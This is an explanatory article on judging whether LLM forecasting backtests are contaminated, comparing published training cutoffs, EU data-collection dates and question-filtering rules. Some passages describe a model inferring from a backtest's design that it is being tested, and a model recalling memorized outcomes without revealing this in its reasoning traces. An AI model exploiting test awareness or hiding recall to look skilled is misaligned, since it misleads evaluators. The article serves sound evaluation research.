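# Was a Forecasting Question Already Answered in a Model's Training Data? Using Training Cutoffs and Cross-Model Agreement

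## Why a resolved question may not test forecasting

Researchers test how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can forecast by asking them how likely a future event is and scoring the answer once the outcome is public. Waiting for events takes a long time, so many researchers use events that are already over and ask the model to answer as if the date were earlier. This tests forecasting only if the model did not learn the outcome in training. Outsiders usually cannot search the training data to check, so they rely instead on the date at which the developer says the data ends and on a comparison of several models' answers.

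### The dates of a forecasting question

A forecasting question is about a future event and has an opening date, a resolution date and a rule for deciding the answer. On Metaculus, a website that scores thousands of forecasters, people can forecast from the opening date until a closing date, and the site expects to settle the question on the resolution date. Metaculus compares the rule to a legal contract because two careful readers should agree on what counts as a yes before either knows the answer.

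The date that matters most for contamination is the outcome date, the day the answer first became public. It may not appear on the question's page, and it can fall well before the resolution date. Metaculus once asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5% before then, so anyone who read the jobs figures knew the answer early. A model trained on those figures could have learned it too, even if its training data ended before the resolution date.

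The forecast date is the date from which the model has to forecast, using no later information. In a live test, it is the current date.

### How researchers score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.95 scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and a forecast of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, the standard baseline for having no information.

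Confident forecasts are risky under this rule, because the same 0.95 scores 0.9025 if the event does not happen. A model that has memorized the outcome can be confident without that risk, so memorization leads to very low scores.

### Waiting, or backtesting

The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, because no training set can contain an outcome that does not exist. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) built *ForecastBench*, a live benchmark, on this principle. Every two weeks they release 1,000 such questions, and they score the forecasts as outcomes come in. The drawback is the wait for results, since some questions are about outcomes 7 days away and others about outcomes 10 years away. A new system has to wait 50 days for a place in the main ranking, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

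A backtest lets researchers score forecasts without waiting for events to resolve. They pick a past date, restrict the system to knowledge from before that date, and ask about events that have resolved since (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a US election, where human forecasters may wait years for their score but researchers can immediately score a model whose training data ended before the vote.

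Suitable questions are scarce, though. The most capable models tend to have the most recent training data, which leaves the fewest later events to ask about, and a fair comparison of several models needs questions from after all of their cutoffs. Using older questions and telling the model to ignore what it knows only partly solves the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* on nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Without any instruction, the models scored far better on questions that resolved before every model's cutoff than on those that resolved after every cutoff. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of that gap.

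The leak was not evident in the models' written reasoning either. Models trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning produced traces with almost no references to later events, yet they had the larger remaining gap (0.097 Brier points, against 0.067 for the other models). Later questions may also be harder, which would widen the gap even if the models remembered nothing, so Li and colleagues compared models with different cutoffs on the same questions. They found that the difference followed the cutoffs.

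### How an outcome gets into the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once people use the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, often using newer data. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists public internet text, public and private datasets, text that other models generated, and some user data, any of which could include news of an outcome. Karger and colleagues note that developers usually estimate a cutoff from the pretraining data, so post-training can add knowledge from after the stated date.

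The concern here is what a model's weights hold when it has no search tool. Leaks through web search are a separate problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that date-filtered Google results still revealed the answer to 41% of the questions they examined.

A model can learn the answer to a forecasting question from training data that doesn't contain the question. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. The economic events that decide the answer also generate a lot of ordinary text about things like layoffs and government budget trouble. A model trained on this text learns the outcome without seeing the question, and a search of the training data for the question's wording would find nothing. Angulo, Yeste and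 Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this temporal contamination. It affects a question written yesterday as much as an old one, provided the event happened before the end of the training data.

Zhang and Stadie distinguish a memorized outcome from later evidence that only points towards it. Such evidence can improve a Brier score more than one might expect, because the score squares the error. In the earlier example of a 0.6 forecast on an event that happened, evidence that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.04. This is three quarters of the improvement that memorizing the outcome would give. The calculation assumes that leaked evidence moves the forecast in the right direction, which may not happen on every question. A question can therefore be contaminated even for a model that never saw the final result. *WorldReasoner*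 (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that models with recent cutoffs can look artificially strong because many of the test questions were already under way during the period their training covered.

### Four cases that look alike

In the simplest case, a researcher asks a model a resolved question, and the training data contains neither the outcome nor anything earlier that gives it away. The model can then only estimate how likely each outcome is, which is what researchers want a backtest to measure.

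The outcome may also be in the training data without the model being able to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they had it continue the original passage from just before the fact, or asked about the fact in that context. To test recall, they asked questions without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning at length. The standard was strict, because a model had to answer four versions of the question, two of them in reverse (from the answer back to the subject). The facts were also stable ones from an encyclopedia, whereas a minor election result from last spring will have appeared much less often in the training data.

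*Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. A small hint is sometimes enough to test for such knowledge. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a probe that gives the model only the first fragment of the answer to complete.

Such questions aren't necessarily safe, because an outcome that a model fails to state when asked "what happened?" might still affect the probability it assigns. A yes-or-no forecasting question already names the event, so the model only has to recognize the outcome, which is easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that models that did worse on reversed questions did not do worse on them when they could pick the answer from a list.

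The most common worry is that the outcome is in the training data and the model recalls it. The forecast is then a report of something that has already happened. The model's reasoning trace may not mention the recall, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the traces showed no sign of it.

Finally, a model can sometimes infer an outcome from earlier facts even when the outcome is absent from its training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested this with small models whose training text stops at a known year, so they cannot have seen what came later. The researchers gave each model only a calendar quarter and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They then paired strong quarters with weak ones and counted how often the model rated the strong quarter as more likely to be above 2%. Guessing would be right half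 the time. A model with text up to 2011 was right 60% of the time for quarters from 2012 to 2024. Given only the dates of 31 interest-rate changes by the US Federal Reserve after 2011, the same model distinguished rises from cuts 65% of the time. The samples are small, and the researchers do not know which regularity the model used on interest rates. A full forecasting question gives a model far more to reason from than a date, because it includes background on the people and institutions involved.

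The design of a backtest can itself provide a clue to the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a model infers that it is being backtested in 2025 on questions that have all resolved, it can rule out a yes without using any information about her death.

### Why a confident, correct answer settles little

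Suppose two models are asked whether a parliament will pass a budget by the end of March. The first model's training data ends in February, by which time the government has a large majority and the bill has cleared every vote but the last, so it answers 0.95. The second model's training data includes April news reports that the budget passed, and it also answers 0.95. Both score 0.0025, so the score doesn't show which model forecast the result. Angulo and colleagues make the same point with two students who each get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by using the answer key.

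Very accurate forecasts are much weaker evidence of recall than they were in 2024, when language models were poor forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, on live questions, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with long records of unusual accuracy. Its last round of human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more recent contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points. Entrants in the Institute's ranking may use search tools and combine several models, so their results overstate what a single model can do without tools. Still, skill is now a serious explanation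 for a low Brier score, and Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot distinguish it from recall.

### Two checks from outside

One check is to compare the outcome date with the developer's published training cutoff. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for Claude Fable 5 runs until January 2026. An outcome that became public in May 2026 should therefore be missing from that model's weights. One from October 2025 may well be there, but the data could have missed the event or the model could fail to recall it. The conclusion about the May outcome is more secure, but only if the published cutoff covers all of the training, and developers mean different things by the dates they publish. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not as a guarantee for people who design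 tests.

The other check is to ask several models the same question and see whether they give the same answer with similar confidence. Models that have memorized the outcome should agree more than models that are forecasting an uncertain event, because the outcome has one recorded answer. Knowing the models' training cutoffs makes the comparison more informative. Li and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. These scores are averages over many questions. On any single question, two models may agree because both have memorized the result or because both drew the obvious conclusion from the same earlier news.

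## What developers disclose about training dates

Comparing an outcome date with a model's training cutoff is only as reliable as the stated cutoff, which developers usually publish on a product page. The stated cutoff is valuable evidence because only the developer knows the training data, but outsiders cannot verify it.

### A date for customers

Paleka and colleagues point out that the cutoff is a warning to users about stale answers, so it isn't necessarily the date a backtest needs. Users want to know when the model's knowledge becomes sparse, and a few later articles in the training data matter little to them, but one of those articles may contain the answer to a backtest question.

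A wrong date also affects customers and researchers differently. If the published date is three months too early, customers double-check some answers they could have trusted, while a researcher who relies on it includes three months of questions whose outcomes may be in the training data. Developers therefore have little reason to avoid publishing a date that is too early, even though that error does the most damage to a backtest.

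The date may also leave out post-training. For example, Paleka and colleagues say developers may later collect data on which answers users prefer, and this data can leak a small amount of newer information. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), whose *FinCutBench* tests models' financial knowledge monthly, add that developers' dates are hard to compare across models because they vary in scope and definition.

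### Reliable knowledge and the end of the data

Anthropic has made the clearest distinction between two kinds of cutoff. *The next generation of Claude Models* defines the training data cutoff as the broader range of the data used and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Anthropic trained that model on public information through July 2025 (the training data cutoff), but the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025 (the reliable knowledge cutoff).

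The gap between a model's reliable cutoff and its training data cutoff varies from model to model. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* listed a reliable cutoff of February 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a gap of five months. The gap was six months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two months for Claude Opus 4.1, whose dates were January and March 2025. A researcher who knows only the reliable cutoff therefore can't calculate the training data cutoff by adding a fixed number of months.

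Suppose a backtest of Haiku 4.5 includes a question about a local election held in May 2025. A researcher who filters on the reliable cutoff would keep the question, because the election took place three months after that date. But the training data runs to July and could include reports of the result. There may be few of them, since people keep writing about an event long after it happens and most of that later text would have appeared after July. The model might not recall the result, but the filter doesn't rule out that the result was in its training data.

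OpenAI gives a single date for each model. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 but does not define the term or give a separate date for the end of the training data. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model's knowledge becomes sparse around that date or the training data ends then.

Anthropic doesn't always make clear which of its two cutoff dates it is giving. Its help page on training data lists one date per model, described as the date up to which Anthropic trained it. For Haiku 4.5 that date is July 2025, which matches the training data cutoff. For Claude Fable 5 it is January 2026, but Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a site with summaries of each model, gives the same month as the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Either both of Fable 5's cutoffs fall in January 2026, or the help page lists the reliable cutoff as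 if it were the end of the training data.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. If the model's training data ran as far past the reliable cutoff as Haiku 4.5's did, the data could include reports from May. This weakens the earlier conclusion that an outcome from May 2026 should be missing from Fable 5's weights.

Researchers sometimes have to decide what a published date covers. Zhang and Stadie call published cutoffs "documented approximations", but in a comparison of five leading models they interpret them as the end of all training data. They support this with a further test on questions from a period that the models share, and they use only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each cutoff. This margin would be too short if the published date were a reliable knowledge cutoff like Haiku 4.5's, which is the end of February 2025. A question that resolved 30 days after that date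 would still fall about four months before the end of the model's training data.

### Collection dates in EU filings

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The form has fields for the latest date on which the developer collected data and for the period in which its crawlers (programs that download web pages) gathered material.

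These forms show how far data collection can run past a knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date, fourteen weeks after the model's knowledge cutoff and four weeks before its EU release on 3 September. OpenAI says it collected some data "no later than" 6 August, which doesn't literally rule out collecting other data later. But the field is for the latest date, so OpenAI presumably means that collection ended by then.

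OpenAI crawled the web for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013 to May 2026, so even the web pages may extend past the April cutoff. The form does not show where the data from June to August came from. OpenAI gives no dates for its other listed sources, which include private datasets from partners, conversations with users of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, work by hired professionals, and text that other models generated. A user's conversation could include a pasted news article, for example. OpenAI filters these conversations to reduce personal information, but that would not remove an election result.

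Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, whose knowledge cutoff is listed as May 2026 on the Transparency Hub. Anthropic crawled the web for this model until July 2026 and released it on 23 July. The training data also includes chats from users who allowed it and possibly employees' conversations with unreleased models. If an employee discussed that week's news with a test version, the answer to a forecasting question could enter the training data soon after the event.

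The table lists the published cutoffs and the latest dates for training data. The latest date is Anthropic's training data cutoff for the three older Claude models and the collection date from the EU form for the two newer models. The last column shows the EU release date, or the date in the model's identifier for the older Claude models.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Latest training data | Release or version date |
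|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 5 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |

Data can't describe events that happened after it was collected, but it doesn't necessarily cover events up to the collection date. Some of Anthropic's data for Opus 5 comes from printed texts, which may have been decades old when the company acquired them. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's data with other models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Text that those models wrote in July 2026 would contain little about that month unless OpenAI put recent material in their prompts.

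Collection dates are therefore cautious limits. If OpenAI's form is accurate and the company has not trained the model further, an outcome that first became public on 20 August 2026 cannot be in GPT-6 Astra's weights. An outcome from June may or may not be. Using the collection date instead of the release date moves the limit only four weeks earlier for GPT-6 Astra and hardly at all for Opus 5, because Anthropic was still collecting data in the month of release.

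The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these filings. AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's summary for that model a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab's criticisms include that the summary gives inexact dates for the latest data and for the crawling, omits start and end dates for the public datasets, and doesn't state whether OpenAI continues to train the model on new data after the latest collection date. AIAL rates the last omission as low in severity, but it may be the most serious of these for a backtest, because continued training could expose the model to data from after that date. OpenAI's newer form for GPT-6 Astra gives an exact day but also doesn't state whether training continues.

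California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has required similar disclosures since January 2026. Developers must publish when they collected their datasets, a notice if collection is ongoing, and when they first used the datasets in development. The dates of first use could help a researcher, because data first used in the last weeks of training is the most likely to contain recent outcomes. A notice that collection is ongoing is less useful because it gives no end date.

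### Models without a clear date

Some developers publish no cutoff. Paleka and colleagues gave Mistral, a French developer, as an example in 2025.

Anthropic's published dates for its newest models are incomplete. Its *Models overview* lists one date, June 2026, for each of Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the reliable-knowledge and training-data cutoffs. The hub's October 2026 entries for these four models include neither cutoff, although its entries for Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 include a knowledge cutoff. A later version of the overview replaces Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 and lists the same date, June 2026. The two models' training data could still differ, since Anthropic could have added newer material in post-training.

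When a model's training cutoff is missing or unclear, its release date can be used instead. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as a strict upper limit on what the weights can contain. This is safe but excludes some usable questions. For example, a model released in September 2026 can't be tested on outcomes from that summer, even if its training data ended in spring. For models with a published cutoff, Paleka and colleagues suggest adding a buffer of a few months. They also observe that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, so the buffered cutoff may be about the same as the release date.

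### Different records of the same cutoff

Researchers sometimes record dates that don't match the developer's. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, list the stated knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.5 as "late 2024", but OpenAI gives 1 December 2025 in *GPT-5.5*, about a year later. The paper also puts the cutoffs of Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in early 2025, whereas Anthropic's help page lists January 2026 for Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6. The developers' dates take precedence in all three cases, because only the developers know what they trained on and the paper offers no evidence for the earlier dates.

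The mistake did little harm in that study. The researchers asked for forecasts on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, that were still open and would close in September 2026 or later, so no training data could have contained the outcomes. But the researchers put the first closing date at least 19 months after every model's cutoff, when it was actually nine months after GPT-5.5's and about seven months after Opus 4.7's.

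In a backtest, the same error would let in contaminated questions. An evaluator who believed that GPT-5.5's knowledge ended in late 2024 would accept outcomes from January to November 2025 as clean, even though they all fall before OpenAI's published cutoff. GPT-5.5 might then appear to forecast 2025 events very well.

Sources also give different dates for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* gives 31 August 2025, and OpenAI already listed that date in March 2026, the month in the model's version name. One user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that GPT-5.4 could give news without a web search only up to June 2025. The two dates are compatible because the user was describing what the model could recall, and a model may recall less from the last months of its training data. August is the date to record as the disclosed cutoff, and June is an informal estimate of the effective cutoff, the date at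 which a model's measured knowledge drops off.

GPT-5.4's own answer is much further off. In the same forum thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, the user dmarkin reported that the model gives its cutoff as June 2024. Another participant reproduced the error and pointed to the August 2025 date in OpenAI's documentation. An evaluator who asks GPT-5.4 for its cutoff could therefore record a date fourteen months too early.

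Release dates also need checking, because researchers use them as an upper limit on training dates. AIAL gives GPT-5.5's publication date as 7 August 2025, but OpenAI's listed version name contains the date 23 April 2026. The model's knowledge cutoff is in December 2025, so AIAL's date would put the release almost four months before the cutoff. A researcher who took August 2025 as the limit would accept questions from that autumn as clean. Comparing the release date with the cutoff catches this kind of error.

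### Information from system prompts

GPT-5.4's wrong answer appears to come from its system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's first message. According to dmarkin, OpenAI includes a system prompt even when a developer uses the model through its programming interface, and the prompt contains both the June 2024 cutoff and the current date. The current date can matter in a backtest, as in the earlier example about Queen Elizabeth.

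A system prompt can also include news. Paleka and colleagues describe a reported prompt for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from a time when the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024. It stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Asking the model on that website who would win the November 2024 election would not test its forecasting, even if its training data did not include the result. Using the programming interface avoids the website's prompt, but not any prompt that the developer adds there.

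A false cutoff in the prompt can make a model's knowledge appear more limited than it is. dmarkin found that GPT-5.4 declined to "state reliably" facts from after June 2024. If such a model declines to answer a question about an event from early 2025, the event may still be in its training data.

Paleka and colleagues showed that the stated cutoff date can change a model's answer. They asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o for the date in 2023 when US President Joe Biden met Chinese President Xi Jinping. The model, which has a documented cutoff of October 2023, replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they told it in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that the answer came from later training data. Newspapers were already discussing a possible November visit in October, so the model may have guessed the day.

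### Changes behind a model name

A model's release date is an upper limit on its training cutoff only if the weights stay the same after release. Paleka and colleagues report that the vast majority of developers version their models so that the weights do not change. If the weights are downloadable, a researcher can keep a copy to be certain that they stay the same.

For other models, researchers depend on the version name. OpenAI offers snapshots, which are specific versions of a model that developers can lock in to keep its behavior consistent. The name of GPT-5.5's snapshot includes the date 23 April 2026, but OpenAI lists only one snapshot for GPT-6 Astra, and its name has no date. Anthropic's identifier for Haiku 4.5 on cloud services included a date in October 2025, but the identifiers in its newer overview, such as the one for Fable 5.2, do not.

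An undated name makes a change to the model's weights harder to notice, because the name in a researcher's records would stay the same. It doesn't mean that the developer makes such changes. The EU forms may not reveal a change either, because OpenAI applies its disclosures about the types and quantities of GPT-6 Astra's training data to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. An updated version might therefore not come with a new form or a new collection date. If a developer did update the weights without notice, the only certain limit on the training data's dates would be the day of the test. Every question in a backtest resolved before that day, so this limit couldn't rule out that the answers were in the training data.

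## Turning a disclosed month into a filter

To build a backtest, a researcher has to turn the developer's training cutoff into a rule that accepts or rejects each question. Many developers publish only a month, and each question has several dates that could be compared with it. Two researchers who agree on the cutoff can therefore disagree about whether to accept a question.

### Which day of the month to use

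If a model's disclosed cutoff is "August 2025", its training data could end on any day from 1 to 31 August. An outcome that became public on 15 August may therefore fall before or after the true cutoff.

If the disclosed cutoff is August, the safe date to assume depends on how the question will be used. To call a question clean, a researcher should assume that the data runs to 31 August. At worst, this excludes some usable questions. Other tests, such as checking whether a method of detecting contamination works, need outcomes that the model has almost certainly seen. For these tests, the safe assumption is that the data ends on 1 August. An outcome from 15 August is therefore unsuitable for either purpose.

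Even 1 August may be too late for the second purpose. Zhang and Stadie point out that text about events shortly before a cutoff has had little time to reach the training data. A researcher who needs contaminated questions should choose outcomes from well before the disclosed month.

In their comparison of five leading models, Zhang and Stadie take the last day of the month as the cutoff for four: 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, 31 January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 April 2025 for Kimi K2.6 and 31 January 2026 for MiniMax-M3. For GPT-5.5 they use 1 December 2025, the exact day OpenAI publishes. They accept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, so the first eligible day for MiniMax-M3 is 2 March 2026. Counting from 1 January would have used up the whole buffer, because the first eligible day would have been 31 January, which the model's training data may cover.

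*WorldReasoner* lists cutoffs by year and month, such as 2025-08 for GPT-5.4, and gives no rule for converting them to exact dates. The choice of date makes no difference for most questions, but it determines whether a question that opened on 10 August 2025 opened before or after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

### Opening, forecast, outcome and resolution dates

Let C be the cutoff as an exact day, O the day the question opened, F the forecast date, P the day the outcome became public and R the formal resolution date. In a well-designed backtest these dates run in the order O ≤ F < P ≤ R. Three recent studies compare C with three different dates:

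- *WorldReasoner* keeps a question for a given model if C ≤ O, so the question must have opened on or after the model's cutoff.
- Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, require C ≤ F < R. They tested 15 models in 27 configurations (some models ran with several reasoning settings) on 300 resolved questions.
- Zhang and Stadie require C + 30 days ≤ R.

If C is the true end of the training data and the outcome was still unknown on the forecast date, the first two rules keep the outcome out of the model's weights. The resolution rule works only if the outcome became public less than 30 days before the formal resolution, and some outcomes become public much earlier.

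Ma and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome was published one day before the resolution date. They asked for the top three finishers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, with a forecast date of 7 June and a resolution date of 8 June, but a race report dated 7 June already named the drivers. GPT-5.3 Codex found the report by searching and was right in all three trials on its low reasoning setting, but on its default setting it did not search and got no credit. Here the answer came from search rather than the weights, but the same mismatch of dates can affect either. A safer version of the rule is C ≤ F < P, which uses the outcome date instead of the resolution date.

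The rules also differ in how they treat partial information. Suppose the question is whether a chief executive will leave by 30 September, and the forecast date is 20 August. On 28 August a newspaper reports that the board is interviewing successors, and on 5 September the company announces the departure. If a model's training data ends on 31 August, it cannot include the announcement, but it may include the newspaper report, which nobody forecasting on 20 August could have read. A rule based on the outcome date or the resolution date accepts this question, but the forecast-date rule rejects it because the training data runs past 20 August.

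The opening-date rule also rejects it, but is stricter than a backtest needs. News from between the opening date and the forecast date is fair evidence, since a human forecaster would have it too. *WorldReasoner* normally places the forecast date halfway between a question's estimated start and its resolution, so its filter excludes a model whose training data extends into the first half of that period, even though news from then is fair evidence. Its stated reason is that if the question was open before the cutoff, the training data may already contain information relevant to the outcome.

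Two good arguments support this extra strictness. First, if the true cutoff is later than the disclosed one, the time between the question's opening and the forecast date serves as a margin of error. Second, the rule keeps other people's forecasts of the same question out of the training data, because they can't bet on it before it opens. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question on the betting site Manifold about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. A model trained on those bets could repeat the market's probability, which would make comparing the model with the market circular.

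### One question under each rule

The departure question shows how much these choices matter. Suppose it opened on 10 August 2025 and the model's disclosed cutoff is August 2025. The forecast date is 20 August, the outcome became public on 5 September and the formal resolution date is 30 September. For each of these four dates, the table shows whether the question passes if that date must fall on or after the limit at the top of the column.

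| Date that must reach the limit | Rounded down: 1 August 2025 | Rounded up: 31 August 2025 | Rounded up plus 30 days: 30 September 2025 | Training data cutoff five months later: 31 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, 10 August (the date *WorldReasoner* uses) | Keep | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Forecast, 20 August (the date Ma and colleagues use) | Keep | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Outcome public, 5 September | Keep | Keep | Reject | Reject |
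| Resolution, 30 September (the date Zhang and Stadie use, with a 30-day buffer) | Keep | Keep | Keep | Reject |

If the cutoff is rounded down to 1 August, the question passes every rule. This column is the least trustworthy because the training data may run to the end of August, 11 days past the forecast date.

Rounding the cutoff up to 31 August makes the question fail on its opening and forecast dates, since the model may have read news from late August. The question still passes on its outcome date, because data that ends on 31 August cannot contain an announcement from 5 September. Both results are correct, because the model cannot have memorized the outcome but may have evidence that a forecaster on 20 August would not have had.

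The question just passes Zhang and Stadie's 30-day buffer because its resolution date is exactly 30 days after 31 August. But the outcome became public only five days after 31 August, so the real margin is five days. A researcher who applied the same buffer to the outcome date would reject the question.

A researcher can sometimes keep a question by moving its forecast date later. If the model is asked to forecast from 1 September, the question passes the forecast-date rule with the cutoff rounded up, but the model has to look only four days ahead instead of the original 16. Moving the date too far fails. Ma and colleagues set the forecast date one day before the resolution date, which here would be 29 September. Their inequality would hold, but the departure would have been public for more than three weeks by then.

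In the last column, August 2025 turns out to be a reliable knowledge cutoff and the training data runs to the end of January 2026, the same five-month gap as between Claude Haiku 4.5's two cutoffs. The question fails every rule, and the model may well have read the announcement. Choosing the wrong day within August moves the limit by at most 30 days, while misreading the word "cutoff" moves it by 153 days. Careful rounding is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it can't correct a mistake about what the date means.

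### Choosing a buffer or using the release date

A buffer protects against errors in the disclosed date, so its length should depend on how large those errors can be. Thirty days covers a rounding mistake, but not the two- to six-month gaps between the two cutoffs of the older Claude models. The "few months" that Paleka and colleagues recommend would cover most of those gaps.

A long buffer can reach almost to the release date. GPT-5.4's disclosed cutoff is 31 August 2025, and six months later is the end of February 2026. Ma and colleagues use 5 March 2026 as the cutoff for that model. With a buffer that long, the release date is the better choice, because it excludes only a few more days of questions and doesn't require guessing the length of the gap.

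Most of the "admission dates" that Ma and colleagues list appear to be release dates, although they do not say so. GPT-5.4's date falls in the month given in its version name. The date for Qwen 3.5 35B A3B, a model with downloadable weights, is 25 February 2026, one day after the release date that Zhang and Stadie give. GPT-OSS 120B is the clear outlier, with a date of 30 January 2024. This outlier does not affect which questions they admitted, because the earliest forecast date in the set, 11 March 2026, is later than the latest admission date, 10 March.

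These late dates matter more than whether a filter checks the opening date or the forecast date. The opening-date rule would be stricter if both filters used the same cutoff, but they don't. For GPT-5.4, *WorldReasoner* would accept a question that opened in October 2025 with a forecast date in November, because it opened after August. Ma and colleagues would reject it, because November is before 5 March. If OpenAI added newer material between the disclosed cutoff and the release, only the second filter would protect against it.

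The release date is also useful when the disclosed cutoff is vague. For Qwen 3.5 35B A3B, the only documented cutoff Zhang and Stadie found is the year 2026. Rounding up to 31 December 2026 would rule out every question in their set, the last of which resolved in July. For one check, they instead accept questions that resolved on or after 24 February 2026, when the weights became available, because a fixed set of weights can't contain later outcomes.

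This reasoning holds only while the weights stay fixed, which users of a hosted model have to take on trust. Ma and colleagues collected their results in 45 separate runs and note that their request records would not reveal a change to a model between runs. They turned off the providers' browsing tools but could not rule out hidden caches or retrieval on the provider's side. Developers can also update a system prompt after release, as with the Claude.ai prompt that named the new US president. Caches, retrieval, or an updated prompt may give the system later information even if the weights contain none.

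### What a strict filter costs

Every day added to the limit removes questions, and models with recent cutoffs lose the most. *WorldReasoner* started with the same 120 questions for each model. Its filter left 118 for GPT-4o, whose cutoff is October 2023, 108 for each of the two Gemini 3 models, 68 for each of the two DeepSeek V4 models, and 55 for GPT-5.4. The reduction also considerably lowered GPT-5.4's measured accuracy. For a model that is right about half the time, the margin of error is roughly ±9 percentage points with 118 independent questions and roughly ±13 with 55.

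The remaining scores are also hard to compare. GPT-4o's result includes 63 older questions that the filter removes for GPT-5.4. If those questions were easier or harder than the rest, the gap between the two models would partly reflect the choice of questions. Scoring every model on the 55 questions that pass for GPT-5.4 would fix this, since a question that opened after the latest cutoff also opened after all the earlier ones. But then GPT-4o would lose more than half of its usable questions, and the Gemini 3 models would lose almost half. *WorldReasoner* also reports Qwen3.5 397B, which has no disclosed cutoff, on all 120 questions, so its score doesn't belong in the same ranking.

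A still stricter filter would have used 5 March 2026 as the limit in the opening-date rule for GPT-5.4. That would have left no questions for that model, because the last question in the full set of 345 opened on 28 February 2026.

Using one set of questions for every model avoids the comparison problem. Ma and colleagues' 300 questions all pass for all 27 configurations, because they resolved between 12 March and 21 September 2026, after the latest admission date. Zhang and Stadie repeat one of their tests on a period that is clean for all five models, which leaves about 670 of their 1,646 questions. In both cases, the shared set depends on the newest model, so adding newer models makes the shared period start later and removes older questions.

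A recent limit also shortens the horizon, the time between the forecast and the outcome. If a researcher tests a model 60 days after the limit, no resolved question can test a forecast more than 60 days ahead. Ma and colleagues deliberately use questions with a horizon of one day. With a horizon of 30 days, the newest model in their set could only have answered questions that resolved from 9 April onwards. Results over such short horizons reveal little about how well a model forecasts a year ahead.

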